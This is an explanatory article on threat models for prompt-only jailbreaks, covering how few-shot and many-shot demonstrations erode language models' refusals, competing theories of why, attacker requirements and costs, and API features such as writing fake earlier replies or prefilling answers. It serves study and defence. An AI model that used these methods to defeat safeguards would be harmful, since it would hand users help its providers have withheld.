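# Prompt-only jailbreaks through an ordinary API: the threat model for attacks that use in-context learning

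## What is a jailbreak threat model, and what does it have to state?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The models are large language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell both as chatbots and as a paid service for software developers. Some jailbreaks require a copy of the model and a lot of computing power, while others require only text sent through the same service that every customer uses. A threat model specifies the attacker a claim is about by stating what that attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend, and what counts as success. Without one, a customer or regulator can't learn much from a claim that a model is safe or that someone broke it.

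Much of the standard vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. Its latest final taxonomy of attacks on AI systems is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor that focuses on AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions (NIST, 2026). The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the 2025 definitions stand for now.

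### How a deployed model comes to refuse

A language model starts out with no rules and learns in pre-training to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly internet writing. It picks up whatever that writing contains, some of it dangerous. Developers then train it further. In the example pipeline from Vassilev and colleagues, people write a fairly small set of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. People also compare answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. The first model is then trained to produce answers that score well. If the writers and raters favour turning down dangerous requests, refusals become likely. This refusal training changes what the model tends to do, but it need not erase the capabilities the model gained in pre-training, and the NIST taxonomy describes attackers who try to recover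 them.

Providers also put software around the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, groups defences by where they act: filters on the incoming text, instructions in the system prompt, fine-tuning of the model itself, controls that intervene while the model generates an answer, and filters on the finished answer. The system prompt is standing text that a developer places ahead of whatever the user writes. Providers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, check identities, watch accounts and ban them. The term "safeguards" covers all of these measures, from the training to the account checks.

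An attacker may therefore have to get past more than one safeguard to get an answer. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that sends each request to the model and to a separate checker at the same time. The system holds the model's answer until the checker has decided, and if the checker objects, the user sees a refusal, even if the model was fooled. But checkers are often language models too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool them as well and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Multiplying the layers' failure rates together, as if they were independent, will probably underestimate how often the whole system fails.

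### What reaches the model

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. A customer's software sends text, called the prompt, to the provider's servers, where the model runs and returns text. The customer pays by the amount of text and never has a copy of the model. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents and the newest question. In current commercial models, it is large enough for a long novel.

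The model receives all of this as one sequence. The taxonomy traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data sharing a single channel, because the model can follow text as an instruction when somebody meant it only as material to work on. Training can teach a model to give the developer's words more weight than the user's, but this learned tendency doesn't guarantee that it will.

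The model also learns from what is in the window. Suppose a prompt lists three English words with their French equivalents (sea, mer; bread, pain; house, maison) and then ends with "dog". A capable model will answer "chien", without being told to translate or which language to use. If the examples are in Spanish instead, it will answer "perro". This ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, and each example is called a demonstration, or shot. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its behaviour. The effect ends when the examples leave the window, and the next customer gets the same model as before.

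Customers routinely rely on in-context learning, for instance to show a model the format they want. An in-context jailbreak exploits the same ability, using demonstrations in the prompt to get the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking is a variety that uses dozens to hundreds of demonstrations.

### Five things to fix before calling anything secure

A three-digit padlock on a gym locker has 1,000 possible combinations. A passer-by who tries one every two seconds has a 3% chance of opening it in a minute, and is certain to open it if left alone with it for 34 minutes. Someone who knows that the owner always uses the last three digits of a phone number needs one try. Bolt cutters open the lock without the combination, but they fail if the aim is to read a diary in the locker without the owner noticing.

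The lock is the same in every case, but "this padlock is secure" is roughly true against the passer-by and false against most of the others. We can't judge the claim until we know which attacker it refers to. The cases differ in five ways, which also distinguish one jailbreak claim from another.

| Part | Padlock | Jailbreak through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take the contents, or read them unnoticed | One harmful answer, or a method that works across a whole subject |
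| Knowledge | Whether the owner reuses a phone number | Public documentation only, or details of the filters |
| Access | The dial alone, or the shackle too | Text in and text out, or something more |
| Budget | A minute, or half an hour | Calls to the model, money, working hours, skill |
| Success criterion | Open, or open without a trace | Who judges the answer, by what standard, over how many tries |

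Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by goal, which may be to disrupt a service, make it perform wrongly, extract private information, or put it to a use its owner has blocked. Jailbreaks mostly serve the last of these goals. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the attacker's access and knowledge, but it has no heading for budget or the success criterion. Vassilev and colleagues do touch on both elsewhere, where they list a cap on queries among the possible defences and warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck". Leaving out the two headings is reasonable in a catalogue of attacks, but budget and the success criterion often determine whether a claim about one deployed model holds.

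Xu and colleagues define a successful jailbreak formally. Let P be a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T and sends T(P), and the model M returns a response R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true, where the judge is a person or program that decides whether the response fulfils the intent of the request. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P), since the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A model that answers the disguised prompt with something useless has therefore not been jailbroken. Every published success rate also depends partly on the judge, and a lenient judge will make the same attack look stronger.

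Budget and success also interact, as they did with the padlock. The per-attempt success rate is the share of single tries that get a harmful answer. The per-request success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers at least once over all the tries. If each try worked independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and over 99% after 500. The formula is only a guide, because real tries are not independent (a model may refuse some requests however often the attacker repeats them). Even so, a provider and a critic could honestly report 1% and 63% for the same model and the same attack. Xu and colleagues also criticise single success rates because an attack can score well and then fail to reproduce, and because two attacks with similar scores may exploit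 different weaknesses that call for different defences.

*DoubtProbe* carefully states four of the five parts of its threat model but leaves out the budget. The attacker is the user and wants harmful content from a text-only system. This user can submit any text and see whatever the system releases, but cannot see the model's weights or how the checker works. An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the checker and a judge finds the response harmful. The paper sets no limit on the number of tries, and its formal objective is the highest success probability over all possible prompts, which no experiment can measure directly.

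Yin and colleagues could only measure performance on particular collections of attacks, not the worst case that the formula describes. With Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, running the checks, the attack success rate fell from 29.3% to 10.0% on one collection and from 15.2% to 0.1% on another. These are good results, but the remaining success rate is a hundred times higher on the first collection than on the second. Somebody deciding whether to rely on such a defence would want to know which collection is more like the attacks they expect.

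### White-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture, weights and gradients, which are calculations of how a small change in the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. Researchers study white-box attackers mainly to test a system against the worst case, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. A black-box attacker can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's internals. The taxonomy calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they go through interfaces "readily available for normal use". Gray-box attackers have varying levels of knowledge between these two extremes, and might for example know a model's architecture but not its weights.

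The boundary is less strict than these definitions suggest, because an attacker can develop a prompt with full access to an open-weight model and then send it to a closed one, where it sometimes works too. A provider that keeps its weights secret therefore still has to consider attacks developed on open-weight models.

"Black-box" specifies what the attacker can see, but not the attacker's budget or skill. Xu and colleagues record each attack's requirements separately from its access, and the black-box attacks in their table vary widely. Some require the attacker to train a dedicated model to write the prompts, some use an existing language model to write them, and some need only access to the target. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which give an attacker much richer feedback than text alone. A well-funded laboratory and an individual with an ordinary API account can therefore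 both count as black-box attackers. The minimal adversary is the weakest attacker for whom an attack still works. For an in-context jailbreak, that is anyone with an API account who can write a prompt.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its rules, whereas in prompt injection, a third party uses text to attack the user's session. Suppose a person asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page's author has hidden an instruction in it for AI readers to recommend a certain shop. If the summary recommends the shop, the attack has worked, and the person who asked for the summary is its victim.

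People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes widely on language models, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where people meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which the short note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, separate the two by what the attack exploits. Jailbreaking subverts the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection works against an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, so an attack that doesn't rely on this joining is not prompt injection.

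The untrusted text in that definition can be the user's own. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection in much the same way, and call it direct when the user supplies the text and indirect when a third party plants it in something the model will read, such as a web page. A user who overrides an application's system prompt to get forbidden material has thus carried out both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. Keeping "prompt injection" for the third-party case is less tidy as taxonomy, but it makes clear whether the account holder is the attacker or the victim. This matters in practice because a provider can respond to a jailbreak by banning the account that sent it, but banning an account whose model read a poisoned web page would punish the victim.

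The attacker in a prompt-only jailbreak is a paying user with black-box access who wants an answer that the provider has decided to withhold. The remaining questions are what the weakest such attacker needs, how researchers define and limit that attacker in their experiments, and what follows for a company deciding whether to deploy a model.

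## How can examples in a prompt weaken a model's refusals?

In an in-context jailbreak, each harmful demonstration pairs a request that the model would normally refuse with an answer that complies. The attacker's real request comes last, and after enough demonstrations, many models answer it. Researchers have measured this effect in some detail but disagree about why it happens.

### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

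Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, tested four models using one to 20 demonstrations and about 500 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, answered none of the requests without demonstrations, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after 20. The demonstrations didn't need to match the subject of the final request, so the model can't simply have been copying answers from the prompt.

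The three smaller open-weight models in the study had context windows of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), enough for at most 15 demonstrations. During 2023, the longest context windows grew from the size of a long essay to that of several novels. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used the extra space for hundreds of demonstrations.

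Their main target was Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model also now retired. On requests for deceptive material, such as disinformation, it gave harmful answers 1% of the time after eight demonstrations, 18% after 32, 51% after 128 and 73% after 205. The rates were lower for violent or hateful material, at 4% after 32 demonstrations and 39% after 205. The rates were still rising at the longest prompts. A classifier that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time labeled each answer as a refusal or potentially harmful. It didn't grade how useful the answer would be to someone who wanted to do harm.

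### The many-shot law

A success rate of zero looks the same whether an attack is hopeless or about to start working. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers, which can change long before the model actually gives one. It followed a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and P is the probability of the harmful answer given those demonstrations. The minus sign makes the result positive, so a smaller value means the answer is more likely. With natural logarithms, a value of 8 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and a value of 1 to about 37%. E is the average over many requests. C sets the height of the curve at a single demonstration, α sets how fast the curve falls as n grows, and K is the floor it approaches. If K were 3, for example,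 the typical probability could never rise above 5%, however long the prompt.

This relation is called a power law. When K is zero, it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C sets the line's starting height, and α sets its slope. The table uses invented numbers, with K = 0, to show how the effects of C and α differ.

| Demonstrations | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
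|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |

Suppose the attack becomes a practical problem when the value reaches 1, which takes 64 demonstrations with the original model. Doubling C lowers the probability after one demonstration from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 9 million, but the attacker can make up for this with four times as many demonstrations, 256 instead of 64. Halving α leaves the probability after one demonstration unchanged but raises the number of demonstrations needed to 4,096. Somebody who tested these models with a single demonstration would conclude that doubling C was an enormous improvement and halving α was worthless, although halving α helps more against long prompts.

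The formula describes a trend and doesn't convert directly into a success rate. The small values in the table would suit a one-word answer such as yes or no. For paragraph-length answers, the measured values ran into the hundreds because the measure multiplies the probabilities of every token in one exact wording. A model could give the same help in other words, which the measure doesn't count.

### What safety training changed

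Anil and colleagues measured these quantities as Claude models went through both standard stages of safety training, imitation and then learning from scores. Both stages raised C, and neither lowered α. Harmful answers to short prompts became rarer, but each further demonstration helped the attacker as much as it had before training. The middle column of the table shows this pattern.

They then trained the model to respond harmlessly to the attack itself, using attacks of up to ten demonstrations, and tested it with up to 30. Again C rose and α barely moved, and they saw no significant change in K.

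Anil and colleagues acknowledge that raising C may be enough in practice if the context window is short, but this is less reassuring when the window can hold several novels. They also found that combining the demonstrations with another known jailbreak could lower C again, which would undo some of the training's effect. Their results cover the training methods of the time, so a different kind of training might still reduce α.

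Model size also affected the exponent. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to learn faster from demonstrations, and so had a higher α. In the invented example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would halve the number of demonstrations the attacker needs, from 64 to 32. If this pattern held for all models, each larger model would be easier to attack this way unless its safety training also improved. But the pattern may not be general. For an older family of models, tested on two ordinary question sets, Anil and colleagues got an accurate fit from a formula in which size changed only the floor, not the exponent.

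### Ordinary in-context learning

The simplest explanation is that a many-shot jailbreak is in-context learning applied to a bad pattern. A model that continues a list of translations will also continue a list of compliant answers. Anil and colleagues tested six sets of questions unrelated to safety, and the model's performance followed power laws there too. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many unrelated processes produce power laws.

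They also built a toy model to show how such a curve could arise. It summarises each demonstration internally, averages the summaries, and uses the average to answer the final question. With few demonstrations, the average depends heavily on which ones are in the prompt. As the number of demonstrations, n, grows, the average approaches the average over all possible demonstrations. The gap between the expected success rate and its limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The exponents that Anil and colleagues measured varied from model to model, so the toy model shows that averaging can produce a power law, but not that Claude 2.0 worked this way.

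If this explanation is right, a defense that stops a model from learning harmful patterns from its prompt may also stop it from learning useful ones. But the explanation is incomplete because it leaves open which pattern the model learns. The demonstrations fit "the assistant answers every request" just as well as "the assistant answers dangerous requests".

### Evidence for a harmful mode

Another explanation treats demonstrations as evidence. Wei and colleagues describe a model's output as a mixture of two modes, one that tends to produce harmful answers and one that tends to produce safe ones:

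P = λ·P_H + (1 − λ)·P_S

P_H and P_S are the probabilities of a given text under the harmful and safe modes, and λ is the weight of the harmful mode before any demonstrations. Refusal training shrinks λ but is unlikely to bring it to zero, because the training data contains so much harmful text. A harmful demonstration is more probable under the harmful mode than under the safe one, so by Bayes' rule it increases the harmful mode's weight.

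Suppose the odds on the harmful mode start at 1 to 10,000, and each demonstration triples them. The probability of the harmful mode is then 0.8% after four demonstrations, 40% after eight and 98% after twelve. If further refusal training cuts the starting odds by a factor of 81, four more demonstrations cancel this, because 81 is 3⁴. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that the number of demonstrations that suffices grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ, where λ is the harmful mode's starting probability. The proof assumes that every demonstration favours the harmful mode by at least some fixed factor. Training that reduced this factor would help the defender much more than training that reduced λ.

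This fits the finding that safety training changed the starting point but not the rate of learning. However, in the Bayesian example, extra safety training adds a fixed amount to the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, whereas under the power law it multiplies that number. In principle, researchers could use data to distinguish the two curves.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to do this with seven instruction-tuned open-weight models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula and 16.8% for the power law, and most of the differences between the formulas compared were not statistically significant. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula better predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are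 compatible with Bayesian learning, but explicitly don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to the Bayesian fit, tuning lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still made that behaviour dominant. They suggest that developers may do too little of this training compared with pre-training. Their experiments on artificial data give this some support. Small amounts of further training mostly shifted the starting weights, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also changed what the models had learned about each task.

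The latest version of the Bayesian account appeared in September 2026, when Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied it to models that accept images as well as text. If w is the average evidence that one harmful demonstration provides, their formula for n such demonstrations is

log-odds of the harmful mode = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + n·w

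Harmless demonstrations count as evidence for the safe mode, so they offset harmful ones. The results went in the predicted direction on all seven models, including GPT-5.4. In text-only attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, the success rate rose from 21% with no demonstrations to 44% with four harmful ones, 53% with eight and 62% with twelve. Mixing four harmless demonstrations with four harmful ones gave a rate of 39%, slightly below the 44% for four harmful ones alone.

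All of the theories predict a rising success rate, so the rise doesn't favour this one over the others. The exact shape of the rise is more informative, and the simple formula fits it less well. If we treat the success rate as the probability of the harmful mode, the first four demonstrations raised the log-odds by about 1.0 and the next four by only about 0.4, whereas the formula predicts equal increases from equal evidence. The full theory lets each mode produce harmful answers only some of the time, which might explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also perturbed the demonstrations to make them stronger, so their numbers may not apply to plain examples.

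They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by grouping its internal states under different prompts. Two groups fit the data better than one, three or four, as the theory predicts. But a model that either complies or refuses might well show two groups whatever causes it to do one or the other.

### Drift in the model's internal representations

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tracked how harmful demonstrations change a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, placing between one and 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful request. They then plotted the activations on a two-dimensional map. Harmful and harmless requests sent without demonstrations fell into different regions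 of this map.

With one demonstration, the model's internal state for the harmful request was in the harmful region of the map, and the model refused the request. The state moved steadily across the map with two, four and eight demonstrations, and with 16 it was in the harmless region. By then it resembled the model's state for a harmless request, at least on this map.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing it to fine-tuning. An attacker with access to the weights could train the model on harmful examples, and each example would push the weights a little towards harmful answers. They argue that demonstrations in a prompt push the activations in the same direction, although the weights stay as they were. Their approximation for the shift is

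shift ≈ −(η/N) × (sum of N terms, one per demonstration)

where η is the size of the implied training step. Each term is the direction in which the activations would move if the model became worse at reproducing that demonstration's answer. Training makes the model better at it, so the minus sign reverses the direction.

The drift is an interesting observation, but the derivation doesn't establish its cause. It assumes that N demonstrations change the activations as a training step would, then calculates where that step leads. The assumption comes from earlier work, some of it on simplified models. As written, the formula also doesn't explain why the shift would grow with the number of demonstrations, which is the main thing the theory is supposed to explain. It divides the sum by N, so the shift is an average and wouldn't grow with N unless η did too.

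Drift and Bayesian reweighting could both be true. The model might encode the odds on each mode as the request's position on the map. The fine-tuning comparison makes a separate prediction that training a copy of the model on the same demonstrations should move the request in the same direction. Both groups built defences from their theories, but a defence can work even if the theory behind it is wrong.

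### Does the harmful content matter at all?

These explanations all assume that harmful demonstrations are what weaken refusals, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the context matters more. They filled context windows of up to 128,000 tokens with various kinds of material and ended each prompt with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. They tested mostly open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

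One comparison filled the same space with 128 long harmful demonstrations, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Success depended mainly on the total length of the text and much less on the number of demonstrations. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text worked. As the text got longer, success rose early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, rather than climbing steadily as a power law would require.

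The comparison of long and short demonstrations isn't a serious problem for the other theories, because a long demonstration may contain more evidence than a short one. Arora and colleagues found in experiments with artificial data that models learned faster from longer examples. The filler-text result is much harder for these theories to explain, because meaningless text contains no example of compliance.

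However, Kim and colleagues also started each prompt with an instruction, which was malicious in their main experiments. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to full. So the filler may have strengthened a prompt that was already an attempted jailbreak, rather than defeating refusals through length alone.

Training may also explain part of the result. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. When Kim and colleagues tested the 8B model before instruction tuning, harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones, as the other theories predict. After tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful demonstrations and more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta's training may have blocked the attack it targeted but left, or even created, a different weakness.

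### What harmless demonstrations do

Harmless demonstrations are a good way to compare the explanations, because the explanations lead to different predictions about them. In the table, a harmless demonstration is an innocent question with a helpful answer.

| Explanation | Predicted effect of adding harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|
| In-context learning of "the assistant answers every request" | More compliance, as with harmful demonstrations |
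| In-context learning of "the assistant answers dangerous requests" | Little or none |
| Bayesian reweighting | Less compliance, because they are evidence for the safe mode |
| Fine-tuning-like drift | Little, because the model already answers such questions and has little to learn from them |
| Context length | More compliance, as with any text of the same length |

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, ran this experiment in June 2026 on four open-weight models. They tried each of 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks with two random draws of demonstrations. First they fixed the total number of demonstrations, between four and 128, and varied the share that was harmful. Then they fixed the number of harmful demonstrations and added harmless ones. A separate model judged whether each response was a refusal, and they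 counted everything else as compliance.

The share of harmful demonstrations made a large difference on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and a much smaller one on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. That counts against the idea that models learn only a general rule of answering everything. Adding harmless demonstrations reduced compliance with the harmful request on Llama and Gemma. Under Dai and Patel's fitted statistical model, adding 31 of them would roughly halve the odds of compliance on both. Harmless demonstrations had no significant effect on OLMo and increased compliance very slightly on GPT-OSS.

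The Llama and Gemma results fit the Bayesian account best. The OLMo result fits the drift account, or a learned rule specific to dangerous requests. No single account in the table fits the results for all four models.

Context length is the explanation that fits this evidence worst. Dai and Patel repeated the test with harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, similar in length and sentence structure, and compliance still depended on the share of harmful demonstrations in the three susceptible models. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance was about 10 percentage points lower with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations than with none, so the longer context made the model safer. These findings don't refute Kim and colleagues' result outright, since their prompts were up to several times longer and most included a malicious instruction, but they suggest that length matters mainly under those conditions.

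OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from several stages of training, which let Dai and Patel see when its behaviour changed. After the stage in which the model is trained to imitate good answers, harmless demonstrations increased compliance with harmful requests. This effect disappeared after the next stage, a form of preference training called DPO, and didn't return with later training. General helpfulness and compliance with dangerous requests seem to have been linked before preference training but not after it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning apparently had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1, leaving it more susceptible to harmless text. The effect of demonstrations therefore seems to depend on the details of a model's training, and a theory that treats all safety training as a single change in λ or C won't capture this.

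Dai and Patel found that reordering the same set of demonstrations changed the compliance rate by about 13 percentage points on OLMo, 19 on Llama and 35 on Gemma. The simple versions of the theories don't explain this effect. The toy model of in-context learning takes a plain average, the simple Bayesian formula adds up equal pieces of evidence, and the drift formula is also a sum, so order makes no difference in any of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that placement doesn't matter after they spread demonstrations over several turns of a conversation and saw the same upward trend, but that is a weaker test than reordering a mixed set.

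The other result, from Dai and Patel, concerns what models copy from demonstrations. They began every demonstrated answer with the same neutral label and checked whether the model used it. Llama still put the label on 87% of its refusals of harmful requests. It had learned the format without learning to comply, which wouldn't happen if in-context learning were a single process that takes in either the whole pattern or none of it. Gemma almost never used the label when it refused.

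GPT-OSS-20B is the exception to most of this. Its compliance rate was 10% with no demonstrations and stayed low with up to 128 of them, in any order. A model with an α near zero in the many-shot law would behave roughly this way. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B specifically to resist many-shot attacks. If so, the training had an effect that Anil and colleagues tried and failed to produce in Claude 2.0.

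## What does an attacker with ordinary API access need?

An in-context jailbreak consists only of text, so anyone who can send text to a model can try one. Polyakov and Kuznetsov, of the security company Adversa AI, made this an explicit threat model in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (April 2026). They tested their attack on ten OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4. The attack uses about ten demonstrations, far fewer than many-shot jailbreaking, and presents the harmful request as the last item in a pattern for the model to complete.

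### The minimal adversary

Polyakov and Kuznetsov define their attacker by four conditions:

- The attacker reaches the model only through its public API, and can't see weights, gradients, token scores or internal activations.
- The whole attack takes one turn, with no earlier conversation.
- All of the attacker's text goes in the user's message. The attacker doesn't write the system prompt or connect any tools.
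- The attacker may change published settings, such as the maximum length of the answer, but not undocumented ones.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov exclude conversations that escalate over several turns, system prompt injection, attacks through tools or function calls, fine-tuning, and anything that requires white-box access. This leaves a minimal adversary, because "any user with standard API access can execute the attack". They add that the attacker needs no special tools or computing power, and no technical skill beyond the ability to write a prompt.

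These narrow conditions make the result more worrying. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists five parts of the input that an attack can manipulate: the system prompt, the message history, the user's request, the tools and any follow-up messages. Polyakov and Kuznetsov use only the user's request, so their attack could still be sent through the API even if the provider stopped every customer from controlling the other four.

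The threat model describes access in detail but is less complete in other ways. The rest of the paper makes clear that the attacker wants an answer to a particular harmful request, and the success criterion appears in the experimental set-up. But Polyakov and Kuznetsov set no budget and don't consider how the attacker learned the method. They also tested only OpenAI's models. Anyone with an account can send the prompt, but whether it works depends on the model, and six of the ten they tested never gave a harmful answer in their survey.

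"Prompt construction" also covers several abilities. A novice here means someone who can use a chatbot and follow a web page's instructions but has no training in machine learning or in the harmful subject. The table shows which requirements a novice would probably meet.

| Requirement | Does a novice have it? |
|---|---|
| An account | Usually, under their own name and in a supported country |
| Money | Yes, to use a method they already have |
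| A place to put the text | Yes |
| Suitable demonstrations | Mostly, if the attack needs only a few |
| A working method | Only by copying one, and a copy may soon stop working |
| Patience for repeated tries | Yes |
| The skill to check the answer | For some harms, but not for technically demanding ones |

These verdicts are inferences from providers' documentation and from what researchers needed for their attacks. Polyakov and Kuznetsov, Anil and colleagues, and Timm and colleagues all ran the attacks themselves, and none recruited novices to try them.

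### An account and a few dollars

OpenAI may ask customers to verify their identity before they use certain products, features or models, according to its help page *API Organization Verification*. The customer must then photograph an original government-issued document from a supported country or territory, and sometimes take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. The rule was looser when Singh (2025) reported on the plan in *Business Standard*, as one document could verify a new organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said at the time that it wanted to reduce unsafe use. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had.

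Anthropic sells its newest model in two versions with the same capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 requires no access approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes. OpenAI requires separate approval for its specialised cybersecurity and biology models, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Both companies apply their strictest identity checks to specialist products and leave general-purpose models open to ordinary customers. A novice who lives in a supported country and is willing to use their real name can therefore usually get an account.

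Staying anonymous is harder, though organised groups manage it. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to train other models on Claude's output. These campaigns show that account checks can fail, but they operate on an industrial scale, so they are weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

Some people also reach a model through a reseller, without an account at the provider. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request comes from since October 2026. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer rather than the reseller's whole organisation.

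Money is a smaller obstacle. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A 1,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer therefore costs 6 cents on GPT-6 Astra and about 5 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra. Providers charge for reasoning as output, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add 20 cents on Claude Fable 5.2.

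Longer attacks are also affordable. The longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' 2024 study were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Sending that much text to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 56 cents and take up 7% of its context window. Searching for a new method costs more because the attacker also pays for failed attempts. OpenAI also ties its usage tiers to how much credit an organisation has bought, so a new account has lower limits than an established one.

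### What an API caller controls

In a chat app, the user adds one message at a time to a record the app keeps, and the model's earlier replies are the ones it actually gave. An API gives the customer much more control over this record. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's API doesn't store the conversation by default, so the customer's software sends all of it with every request. The customer can also write Claude's earlier replies, which means the model may receive a conversation that never took place.

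Anil and colleagues wrote that the basic form of many-shot jailbreaking needed an API, because its demonstrations imitated earlier exchanges between a user and the model, and ChatGPT and Claude.ai gave users no way to insert such exchanges. But an attacker could have managed without inserting exchanges. When they changed the layout of the demonstrations, the starting height of the many-shot curve changed, but its slope hardly did. They concluded that an attacker forced to use a different layout could still succeed with a long enough prompt.

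Polyakov and Kuznetsov's attack fits in a single user message, which a chat app also accepts, and needs no invented turns. But they tested it only through the API, so their results don't show that it would work in ChatGPT, where OpenAI adds its own system prompt and may use different filters.

The table compares a typical chat app with an API and lists the main restrictions in current documentation.

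| What the attacker might control | Chat-app user | API caller | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No, apart from saved preferences | Yes | Still open on Claude |
| Earlier replies from the model | No | Yes | Still open on Claude, with limits on editing around genuine reasoning |
| Opening words of the next reply | No | Formerly, on Claude | Rejected by Claude models after the 4.5 generation |
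| Sampling settings | No | Yes | Restricted on the newest Claude models and on GPT-6 Astra |
| Token probabilities | No | On some models | Unavailable on GPT-6 Astra |
| Length of the prompt | Up to the app's limit | Up to the context window | About a million tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic's API no longer lets callers write the first words of Claude's reply on models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation, and returns an error if they try. An older documentation page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended this technique to developers for uses such as setting a format or skipping a preamble. It also gave the caller control of the point where a refusal would normally start, and the current guide lists "fewer refusals" among the effects developers might want when they replace it. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms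 and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5, so few models still accept prefilled replies. Polyakov and Kuznetsov never used this technique, so its removal doesn't affect their attack.

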